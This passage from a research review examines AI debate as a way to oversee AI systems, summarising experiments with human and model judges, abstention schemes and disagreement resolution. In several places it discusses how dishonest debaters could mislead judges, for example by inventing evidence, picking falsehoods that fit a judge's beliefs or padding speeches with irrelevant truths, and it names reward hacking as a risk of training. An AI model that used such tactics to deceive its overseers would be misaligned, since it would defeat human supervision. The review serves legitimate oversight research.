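*FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) scores answers over the whole debate instead of counting only the last round. It treats an answer as more likely to be right when an agent adopts it and less likely when an agent abandons it, and it gives later changes less weight because they are more likely to reflect conformity. One version also instructs agents to change their answer only if it is clearly wrong. The scoring helps only if beneficial revisions outnumber harmful ones, and the margin was narrow among the GPT-4o agents that Hao and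 colleagues studied.

### Declining to answer

*From Debate to Decision* does not try to pick the right side. Its method, *conformal social choice*, decides when the system should answer by itself and when it should pass the question to a person:

1. The agents debate a set of calibration questions with known answers, and each gives a probability for every option. The system averages these probabilities.
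2. It finds a threshold that the correct answer's average probability reaches on about 95% of the calibration questions.
3. For a new question, it lists every option that reaches the threshold.
4. If the list has exactly one option, the system gives that answer. Otherwise a person decides.

The list has at least a 95% chance of containing the correct answer if the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. This holds even if the agents' stated probabilities are poorly calibrated, but poor probabilities make the lists longer. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so fewer than 95% of one-option lists may be right. It also applies only to a round chosen in advance, not to a debate that stops as soon as the list shrinks to one option.

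The experiments used three models on 4,158 test questions with up to ten options, from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro. By the last round, the agents had all agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions. The lists had more than one option for 81.9% of these, so the system would have sent them to a person. It would also have sent 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which the agents unanimously gave the right answer. About 96% of the unanimous answers that it would not have sent to a person were right, compared with 85% of all unanimous answers.

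A simpler rule, answering only when the highest average probability was at least 95%, did about as well. It would have flagged 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method's advantages are its guarantee and the list of plausible options it gives the person who takes over.

Its usefulness varied widely by subject. In law, an option needed an average probability of only 0.3% to make the list, which contained 6.9 options on average. The system would have sent a person nearly all the questions the agents agreed on, whether they were right or wrong.

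In mathematics, the lists nearly always had one option, and the method flagged only 4 of the 35 unanimous wrong answers. The agents were right so often that the method could miss almost all of their shared mistakes and still stay roughly within the permitted error rate of 5%. The guarantee limits how often the list omits the correct answer, but does not require the system to detect cases where all the agents are confident and wrong.

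## Experiments with human judges

Referring a doubtful question to a person helps only if that person can answer it. Judged debate is meant to help people answer questions they could not settle alone, and since 2022 several research groups have tested whether it does.

### Stories the judge cannot read

In the early tests, people debated the answers to hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of debate did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) then hid the story from the judge, who saw only the debaters' arguments and the excerpts they chose to reveal. Judges were more accurate after these debates than after consultancy, but Michael and colleagues found no such benefit when the debaters were language models.

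Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate improved human judges' accuracy. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. The final test gave 21 judges 47 questions each and yielded 953 judgements.

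| | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who read the whole story score about 89% on questions of this kind, so debate brought judges close to that level. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference.

Hiding the story ensures that the judge knows less than the debaters, which stands in for the gap between a person and a more capable AI system. It also allows a dishonest speaker to conceal evidence. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues reviewed their judges' mistakes and found a similar problem in consultancy, where the judge had most often failed to get the key quotations from a consultant arguing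 for the wrong answer. In debate, mistakes usually occurred because the debater with the right answer chose quotations poorly.

Much of debate's advantage here therefore seems to come from a debater being able to show the judge a passage that their opponent left out. This depends on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

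They also varied how persuasive the speakers were, mainly by having a model write up to 16 drafts of an argument and keeping the one most likely to win over a judge. They measured the effect with AI judges only. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the selection helped the side with the right answer more than the other side, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

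### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. Copies of GPT-4o, supplied with reference sources, acted as debaters or consultants for three rounds, and judges could question them. Judges recorded an answer before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

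| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, with final accuracy 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be chance. But both groups gained seven points from debate compared with their first answers. The difference between debate and consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

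Consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. When a consultant contradicted a judge's first answer, 75% of the judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 51% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. Judges were also overconfident. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, so a judge who always reported an uninformative 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than that, and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better. In a later version of the study, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and found that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

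In 2026, Carro and colleagues instead picked ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. For each subject, they wrote one true and one false general statement, and ten pairs of specific statements that fit them. One false general statement is that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. The matching specific question is whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or paid for research and then gave up. In the debate, the side defending the true statement cites Concorde, and its opponent replies that nobody can ban something that does not exist.

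Each judge first chose between the general statements, which showed whether they started with a correct or a mistaken view of the subject. Carro and colleagues kept the two groups roughly equal in size, so that the debates could make judges either more or less accurate. Judges then answered the specific question, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

Accuracy among the 92 judges in the main debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After the debate, 19 judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4 switched from right to wrong. Among 80 judges who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

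The rise in the debate group is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few judges, the final figure of 57.6% is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Another 232 people read a debate and answered again before taking part in a group discussion. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller than the headline gain but more reliable, and the final accuracy is clearly above 50%.

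Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the 95% interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no benefit.

### Fewer correct answers lost

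Both experiments recorded answers before and after, so we can calculate how many judges made a beneficial revision and how many made a harmful one. The row for science debates covers the 324 judges who answered the same question before and after the debate.

| | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
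| Science, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Science, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both experiments, debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from judges who were right at the start and stayed right. Debate did not correct more mistakes than consultancy did. Because a consultant faces no opposition, one who argues for the truth corrects many mistaken judges, but one who argues for a falsehood can also talk judges out of a correct belief. In a debate, one of the debaters defends that belief.

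Neither experiment included judges who answered twice without hearing any arguments, and people, like language models, may change their answers on a second look. Random changes would affect right and wrong answers at similar rates, but after a debate judges were more than twice as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one.

### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates on science to eight language models, again asking for an answer before and after.

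| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are too large to put down to chance. The paper's title says that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker models do not. This describes how accuracy changed during the debate, but all but one of these models ended up at least as accurate as the human judges. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had less to learn from the debate than people, who started near 50%.

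The small models also tended to favour whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, so this bias pulled the averages towards 50%.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold the true or the false general view of each subject. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever view it had been given. Among copies with the false view, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false view, however, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that keeps its answer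 may be obeying the first instruction rather than finding the arguments weak.

Rahman and colleagues got better results from a similar method. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other traits of their human judges. These simulated judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the traits. The human judges were right after 70.1%, and GPT-4o without the traits was right after 69.8%.

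### Combining several judges

One possible way to improve on a single judge's 59% accuracy is to use more judges. Carro and colleagues put 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three, matching judges who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

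The individual judges in these groups gained 13 points from the debate, and the majority gained 19. This difference is expected, because voting exaggerates a lead in either direction. If three independent judges are each right 48% of the time, their majority is right 47% of the time, but if each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. Debate therefore improves a panel's accuracy more than a single judge's if it lifts the typical judge from below 50% to above it. Panels in which most members began with a mistaken general view improved from 19.4% to 41.7%, so their majority was still wrong more often than right.

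In another condition, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then discussed the question for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Six people corrected a mistake and seven abandoned a right answer, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. These discussions were in effect small multi-agent debates, with almost no drift in accuracy.

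The human groups did not have to agree on an answer, so the only evidence on forced consensus comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues built panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving two copies one general view and the third the opposite view. Half the panels had a mistaken majority, which kept accuracy near 50%. After reading the debate, panels that voted were right 53.8% of the time, or 55.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Judges who discussed the question without having to agree were right 50.0% of the time. Panels that had to reach a consensus were right 44.0% of the time, down from 49.0% for the majority view just before they conferred.

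Most of that last drop may reflect the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted the roughly 4% of panels that never agreed as wrong. But the requirement to agree did pressure judges to conform. When the panel had to agree, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Without that requirement, the figures were 25% and 8%.

In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of seven identical copies it lowered accuracy slightly. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve accuracy in any arrangement. This evidence suggests that judges on a panel should record their votes before they talk to one another, and that requiring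 them to agree is more likely to hurt than help.

### Believing the model

In all these experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In normal use, an AI system is usually right, and its users know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how well people supervise a model under those conditions.

Recchia and colleagues first re-examined an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people chatting with a language model answered knowledge questions better than either the people or the model could alone. This looked like successful oversight, but Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that people who ended up with the right answer had written fewer messages than those who did not (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and that accuracy was highest when people had written none. Many participants may simply have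 given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they did not.

That strategy can score higher than either partner alone without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of the others. Together they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70, or 82%, even though the person accepts every wrong answer the model gives on the questions they can't answer themselves. As models improve, the person can contribute on fewer questions.

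In a first experiment, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People were right 69% of the time with its help, and 73% when they also read one argument for each answer, a single-turn debate. The 73% is not distinguishable from the model's own accuracy.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer without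 checking it.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and had taken this as support for it. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

Recchia and colleagues did not test a multi-turn debate, in which an opponent with a reason to look for contrary evidence might supply what these participants failed to find. Their results do suggest a harder standard for debate experiments to beat, open consultancy, in which the model gives its own best answer. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

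The debate experiments would probably not meet that standard. In the study by Khan and colleagues, a model that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, while people who judged debates answered 88% correctly. On the science questions, the five commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, and people were right 59% of the time after one. Someone who believed any one of those models would have been right far more often than the judges, but would have caught none of its mistakes. It would be more informative to measure how often a debate leads people to reject a wrong answer that the model chose itself.

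### Stronger and less honest debaters

Debate is meant for supervising systems far more capable than the judge, but none of these experiments had such debaters. The speakers' only advantage over the judge in the story experiments was having read the text. Carro and colleagues used a model that outscored their AI judges on standard tests, but they concede that the gap was narrow for the commercial models. Their questions are hard for people because they involve unfamiliar facts, but they do not require long chains of reasoning. Each debater had only three turns of 100 words, which leaves little room for the long arguments with a hidden flaw that defeated honest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments.

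The debaters arguing for something false were also models that developers had trained to be honest, and they were following instructions. Khan and colleagues found that a model was more persuasive when it had the right answer. This may be because the truth is easier to defend, as Irving and colleagues hoped, or because these models had little practice at lying. A system trained to deceive might not have this disadvantage, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with one.

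In these experiments the researchers assigned the statements, so the results measure judges' average performance over a fixed list. They don't show how judges would do against a deceptive system that chose its falsehoods to exploit their weak points. Such a system could pick claims that fit what the judge already believes. In the science experiment, judges who began with a mistaken view of the subject were still wrong more often than right after reading the debate.

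## Experiments with model judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many experiments replace them with a language model that is weaker than the debaters. The weaker model stands in for a person supervising a more capable system. A model could also be the actual supervisor, because developers already use models to grade other models' answers during training. Results from these experiments are mixed. When Carro and colleagues showed their science debates to eight models, accuracy rose for GPT-5.2 but fell for Claude Sonnet 4.

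### Nine tasks and four judges

Before 2024, researchers had tested debates between language models mainly on stories that the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge never saw. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, the debaters and the judge saw the same material. The last task added images. The debaters were two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and, for comparison, Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

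Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every kind of task. When the judge could not see the article, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, more accurate than when answering alone, but giving the judge the article helped more. When everyone saw the same material, debate made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate than when answering alone, made GPT-3.5 more accurate, and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They also suspect that training prepares models much better for answering questions directly than for judging a debate.

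The experimenters assigned the sides in these tests. Kenton and colleagues looked at the cases where the consultant, or one of the two debaters, was arguing for the answer it would have chosen itself. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In open debate, judges accepted slightly fewer of the right choices than in open consultancy but rejected far more of the wrong ones.

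That difference can matter even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who accepts every answer is right 84 times. A second judge, who also hears an opponent, rejects 8 of the 16 wrong answers but also 8 of the right ones, and so is right 84 times too. If their verdicts were used as rewards in training, the first judge would reward all 16 wrong answers and the second only 8.

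### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments around this use, grading a stronger model's answers. A proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. Each then makes two more speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is right. The comparison condition is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge sees the whole problem and the whole solution in every condition, so debate cannot help merely by revealing hidden text.

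The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a computer can check. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added olympiad-level mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

Their main measure is *macro-F1*. An F1 score combines the share of solutions the judge accepts that are right with the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this score with the corresponding one for wrong solutions. If 60% of solutions are right and the judge accepts every solution, accuracy is 60%, but macro-F1 is 0.375, because the score for wrong solutions is zero.

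The table gives macro-F1 for each pairing. The last column gives the difference in plain accuracy between full debate and consultancy, in percentage points.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
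| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

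Accuracy was clearly higher after debate than after consultancy in five of the eight pairings. The gains of 1.5 points or less could be chance. But in mathematics, all three judges scored 7 to 11 points of macro-F1 lower when they heard the proposer defend its solution than when they saw only the solution. Compared with seeing only the solution, full debate helped in four pairings, and the gain for gpt-oss in mathematics disappeared.

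A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 can favour debate even when judges are guessing, because it penalises a judge who says "right" too often. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating the score of a judge who guesses at random but calls the same share of solutions right. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the penalty accounts for about one point of a 14-point difference.

The wording of the judge's instructions mattered more. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example themselves. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the larger Qwen pair's score on code rose from 0.692 to 0.774 for consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 for debate. This roughly halved debate's advantage over consultancy, to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more reliable estimate. Extra computation does not seem to explain the advantage,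 since adding a second consultant with an independent solution brought no clear gain for this pair and made the smaller Qwen pair's judge worse.

### What the critic has to add

Models are usually better at checking solutions than at producing them. In the five pairings on code and puzzles, the debaters solved 60% to 74% of the tasks themselves but scored 76% to 91% as critics. All five pairings had this advantage, so it can't explain why debate helped in only three.

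In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution, and judges who read the critic's message scored within three points of the critic. By contrast, on code the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better.

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with a copy of the debaters' model. This judge scored 0.801 when it saw only the solution, compared with 0.661 for the smaller judge, but the score after debate barely changed. The new judge was better at finding errors on its own, so it gained less from debate, and debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.

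The judge also has to check what the critic says. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a programming problem that asks for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if $s < n$. Working alone, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is $2n - 1$, reached when every other node hangs directly from the root. The judge confirmed this and tried $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, which is impossible because the sum must be at least 5. It then rejected the program.

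In a failed debate, the gpt-oss critic correctly noticed that a program gave the wrong output for $n = 0$. The judge produced a table of checks that included a special rule for this case, which the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often judges had done their own checking. On code, the gpt-oss judge had done so in 67–82% of the reviewed verdicts without a critic and 16–31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge also checked less often with a critic, while judges in the three successful pairings still checked in at least 91% of cases. The other two pairings each had both a weak critic and a judge that checked less, so the results from these five pairings can't show which problem mattered more.

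A judge may do a lot of checking in the verdicts it gets right and still be misled by a bad critic. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it labels correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference arises because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues concede that the judge is probably often just "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict.

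If a judge is only about as accurate as the critic, a developer could use the critic's verdict directly. The judge is needed when the critic might be dishonest, but here neither model had to defend a position it thought was wrong. The commenter on the post called the method a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial and plan to train models under both adversarial and non-adversarial rules.

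### Whether extra rounds help

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, judges reached the same verdict on 94–99% of solutions whether they read only that message or the full debate. In mathematics, the smaller Qwen pair scored five points lower with the later messages than without them. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one.

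In the proofs, by contrast, each round narrows the dispute to one part of the previous claim, and the judge may be unable to decide anything before the last round. The debates in these experiments had no rule requiring this narrowing. The debaters wrote ordinary prose, and a good first objection already named something small enough to check. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines debate without such a structure.

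Later rounds may become more useful once models have been trained to use them, or when an answer is too long for a debater to identify its weak point in one message. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to grading answers with existing models.

Mathematics problems with a single final answer were a poor test for critics. In pilot debates, models often reached the correct answer through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems published too recently to be in their training data. A critic could therefore prove that a step was wrong without showing that the answer was wrong. Elasky and colleagues want to move to problems where the grader scores each step.

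### When checking misleads the judge

Checking can also make a judge less accurate. In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about the politics and history of three invented continents. Both debaters could read a page-long description of the relevant continent, but the judge could not. Instead, the judge could have another model check a limited number of factual claims from the debate against the description and answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

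| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

The stronger judge was almost always right when it could ask no questions, but made more than four times as many mistakes when it could ask one. It made no mistakes when it could ask 20, though that result comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others.

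Two kinds of error explain the harm. The larger judge got some verdicts wrong only when it could ask questions, and in about 60% of these, the model answering its questions had wrongly contradicted the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention any dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed", but the model answered "no". The smaller judge's new mistakes mostly came from confirming a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusting the rest of that debater's case.

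The first problem might disappear with a more reliable source of answers. The second could affect human judges too, since a dishonest debater can fill a speech with true but irrelevant details.

Elasky and colleagues saw a related failure in some debates where the proposer and the critic had correctly agreed. Their original prompt required the judge to work through a concrete example. Some judges made arithmetic mistakes while doing so, invented a counterexample and overruled both debaters. Kenton and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding either had no effect or reduced accuracy. They suggest that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better arguments.

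### Debaters who may change their answer

All these debaters had to keep the position they started with. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared this rule with one that lets both sides change their minds. They gave two strong models from different companies multiple-choice questions from GPQA and SuperGPQA, which test graduate-level knowledge, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. They kept the 620 cases in which the models disagreed and exactly one was right.

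In the debate condition, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, the two models shared the goal of finding the right answer. Each turn had three steps:

1. Each model reads the other's last argument and identifies the *crux*, the premise, inference or smaller question on which the disagreement depends.
2. It reconsiders its answer in light of the crux, then keeps it or adopts the other model's answer.
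3. It writes a new argument.

The exchange ended when the models agreed, or after five turns. A weaker judge, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B, then read the transcript and answered the question. In a further condition, the judge read five turns of argument from each model, but the models never saw each other's work. These are the average scores:

| Models | Stronger model's first answers | Separate arguments | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
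|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Without help, the judges averaged 19.6%. Debate raised their average to 49.2%, about what they would score by picking one of the two proposed answers at random. Disagreement resolution scored 12.9 points higher than debate on average, and higher in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and test.

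Holding models to their first answer cannot be the only reason debate did badly, because the models that argued separately never changed their answers either, and their judges scored 57.0%. Letting the models respond to each other while they defended fixed positions seems to have confused the judges. Disagreement resolution lets models switch answers, but it also tells them to cooperate and to look for a crux, and the experiment did not test these changes one at a time.

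The judge did almost nothing to resolve disagreements. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases on each test, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result depended on which answer the models settled on, so the method is in effect a multi-agent debate between two agents.

Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated. The main idea is simple. A judge with no ability at all picks one of two opposing answers at random and is right half the time. If the models agree on the right answer with probability $P_{\text{right}}$, agree on the wrong one with probability $P_{\text{wrong}}$, and otherwise still disagree, the same judge is right with probability

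$$P_{\text{right}} + \tfrac12\left(1 - P_{\text{right}} - P_{\text{wrong}}\right) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(P_{\text{right}} - P_{\text{wrong}}\right).$$

Disagreement resolution therefore helps such a judge exactly when the models settle on the right answer more often than on the wrong one.

On average, the models moved toward the correct answer. Exactly one model in each pair was right at the start of every exchange, so the pair's average accuracy began at 50%, and it rose to about 62%. Identical agents who only count answers show no such average gain. One reason for the difference may be that the more accurate model in each pair switched answers less often, as in the earlier example of two unlike agents. Claude switched in 46% of its turns and GPT-4o in 86%, while Kimi switched in 35% and GLM in 66%. Part of the gain may also have come from reconsidering the question, since there was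 no control group in which the models did so alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude as judges instead fell to about 38%.

Jiang and colleagues attribute success to good calibration, but their evidence is weak. They score each move by the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. Scores were about 0.1 for moves that ended on the right answer and 0.5 for moves that ended on the wrong one. A model that always reported high confidence, which they count as 0.75, would get similar scores, 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. This suggests that the models were confident whether they were right or wrong.

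About a third of the disputes ended with both models agreeing on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*. The method also assumes that both models are honestly trying to find the right answer. A dishonest model could refuse to concede, or concede only when it served its aims. Jiang and colleagues think debate is just as vulnerable to dishonest models.

The results from Jiang and colleagues favour letting models change position when the aim is to answer a question now. Irving and colleagues fixed positions so that training would reward the best opening answer. The Jiang experiment involved no training, so it cannot show whether that incentive works.

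### Why the results differ

Debate's benefit depends heavily on what the judge can see. Kenton and colleagues used the same debaters and judges throughout, and debate had a consistent advantage over a judge working alone only when an article was hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues also hid the stories from the judge, and verified quotations accounted for much of the large gains they reported.

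Debate also seems to work best when the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters is neither very small nor very large. A judge as capable as the debaters can find most errors alone. A much weaker judge may be unable to tell which side has the better argument. This is why disagreement resolution helped Jiang and colleagues' weakest judges, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges with greater general ability did better in debates about common misconceptions, while the debaters' success rate did not change as their ability rose.

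How much debate appears to help depends on the baseline it is compared with. Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is probably easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues avoided that problem, but the benefit they measured still depended on how the prompt affected consultancy. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, neither form of discussion beat the stronger model's first answers on average, although nobody could know in advance which model would be stronger on a new kind of question.

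Finally, the source of the wrong answers matters. Kenton and colleagues paired each right answer with a randomly chosen wrong option, and their judges caught more of these than of the wrong answers a consultant had chosen itself. The researchers suspect that questions that mislead a strong model are also harder for the judge. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a strong model had chosen every wrong answer, and judges who saw a debate did no better than chance. The wrong solutions in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were also the model's own, but a judge could often confirm an error by working through a single example. Experiments that assign the wrong answer probably make judging easier than in real supervision, where judges must catch the model's own mistakes.

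## Experiments in which debaters are trained or optimised to win

In most experiments with human and model judges, researchers had existing models debate without training them to win. But Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, so the main question for oversight is whether a model that learns to win debates also learns to give correct answers.

Training could have the opposite effect. A debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, so if bluster works better than a sound argument, it will learn to bluster. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits mistakes in the scoring to raise its reward without improving its work.

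Besides judge accuracy, some of these experiments measure *answer accuracy*, the share of questions that the trained system answers correctly, which is what its users would notice. Both can change over training, as the model changes. Judge accuracy can also change over the rounds of a single debate, while the model stays the same. The martingale theorem is about changes over rounds of discussion, so it doesn't predict the effect of training.

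### Opponents who choose pixels

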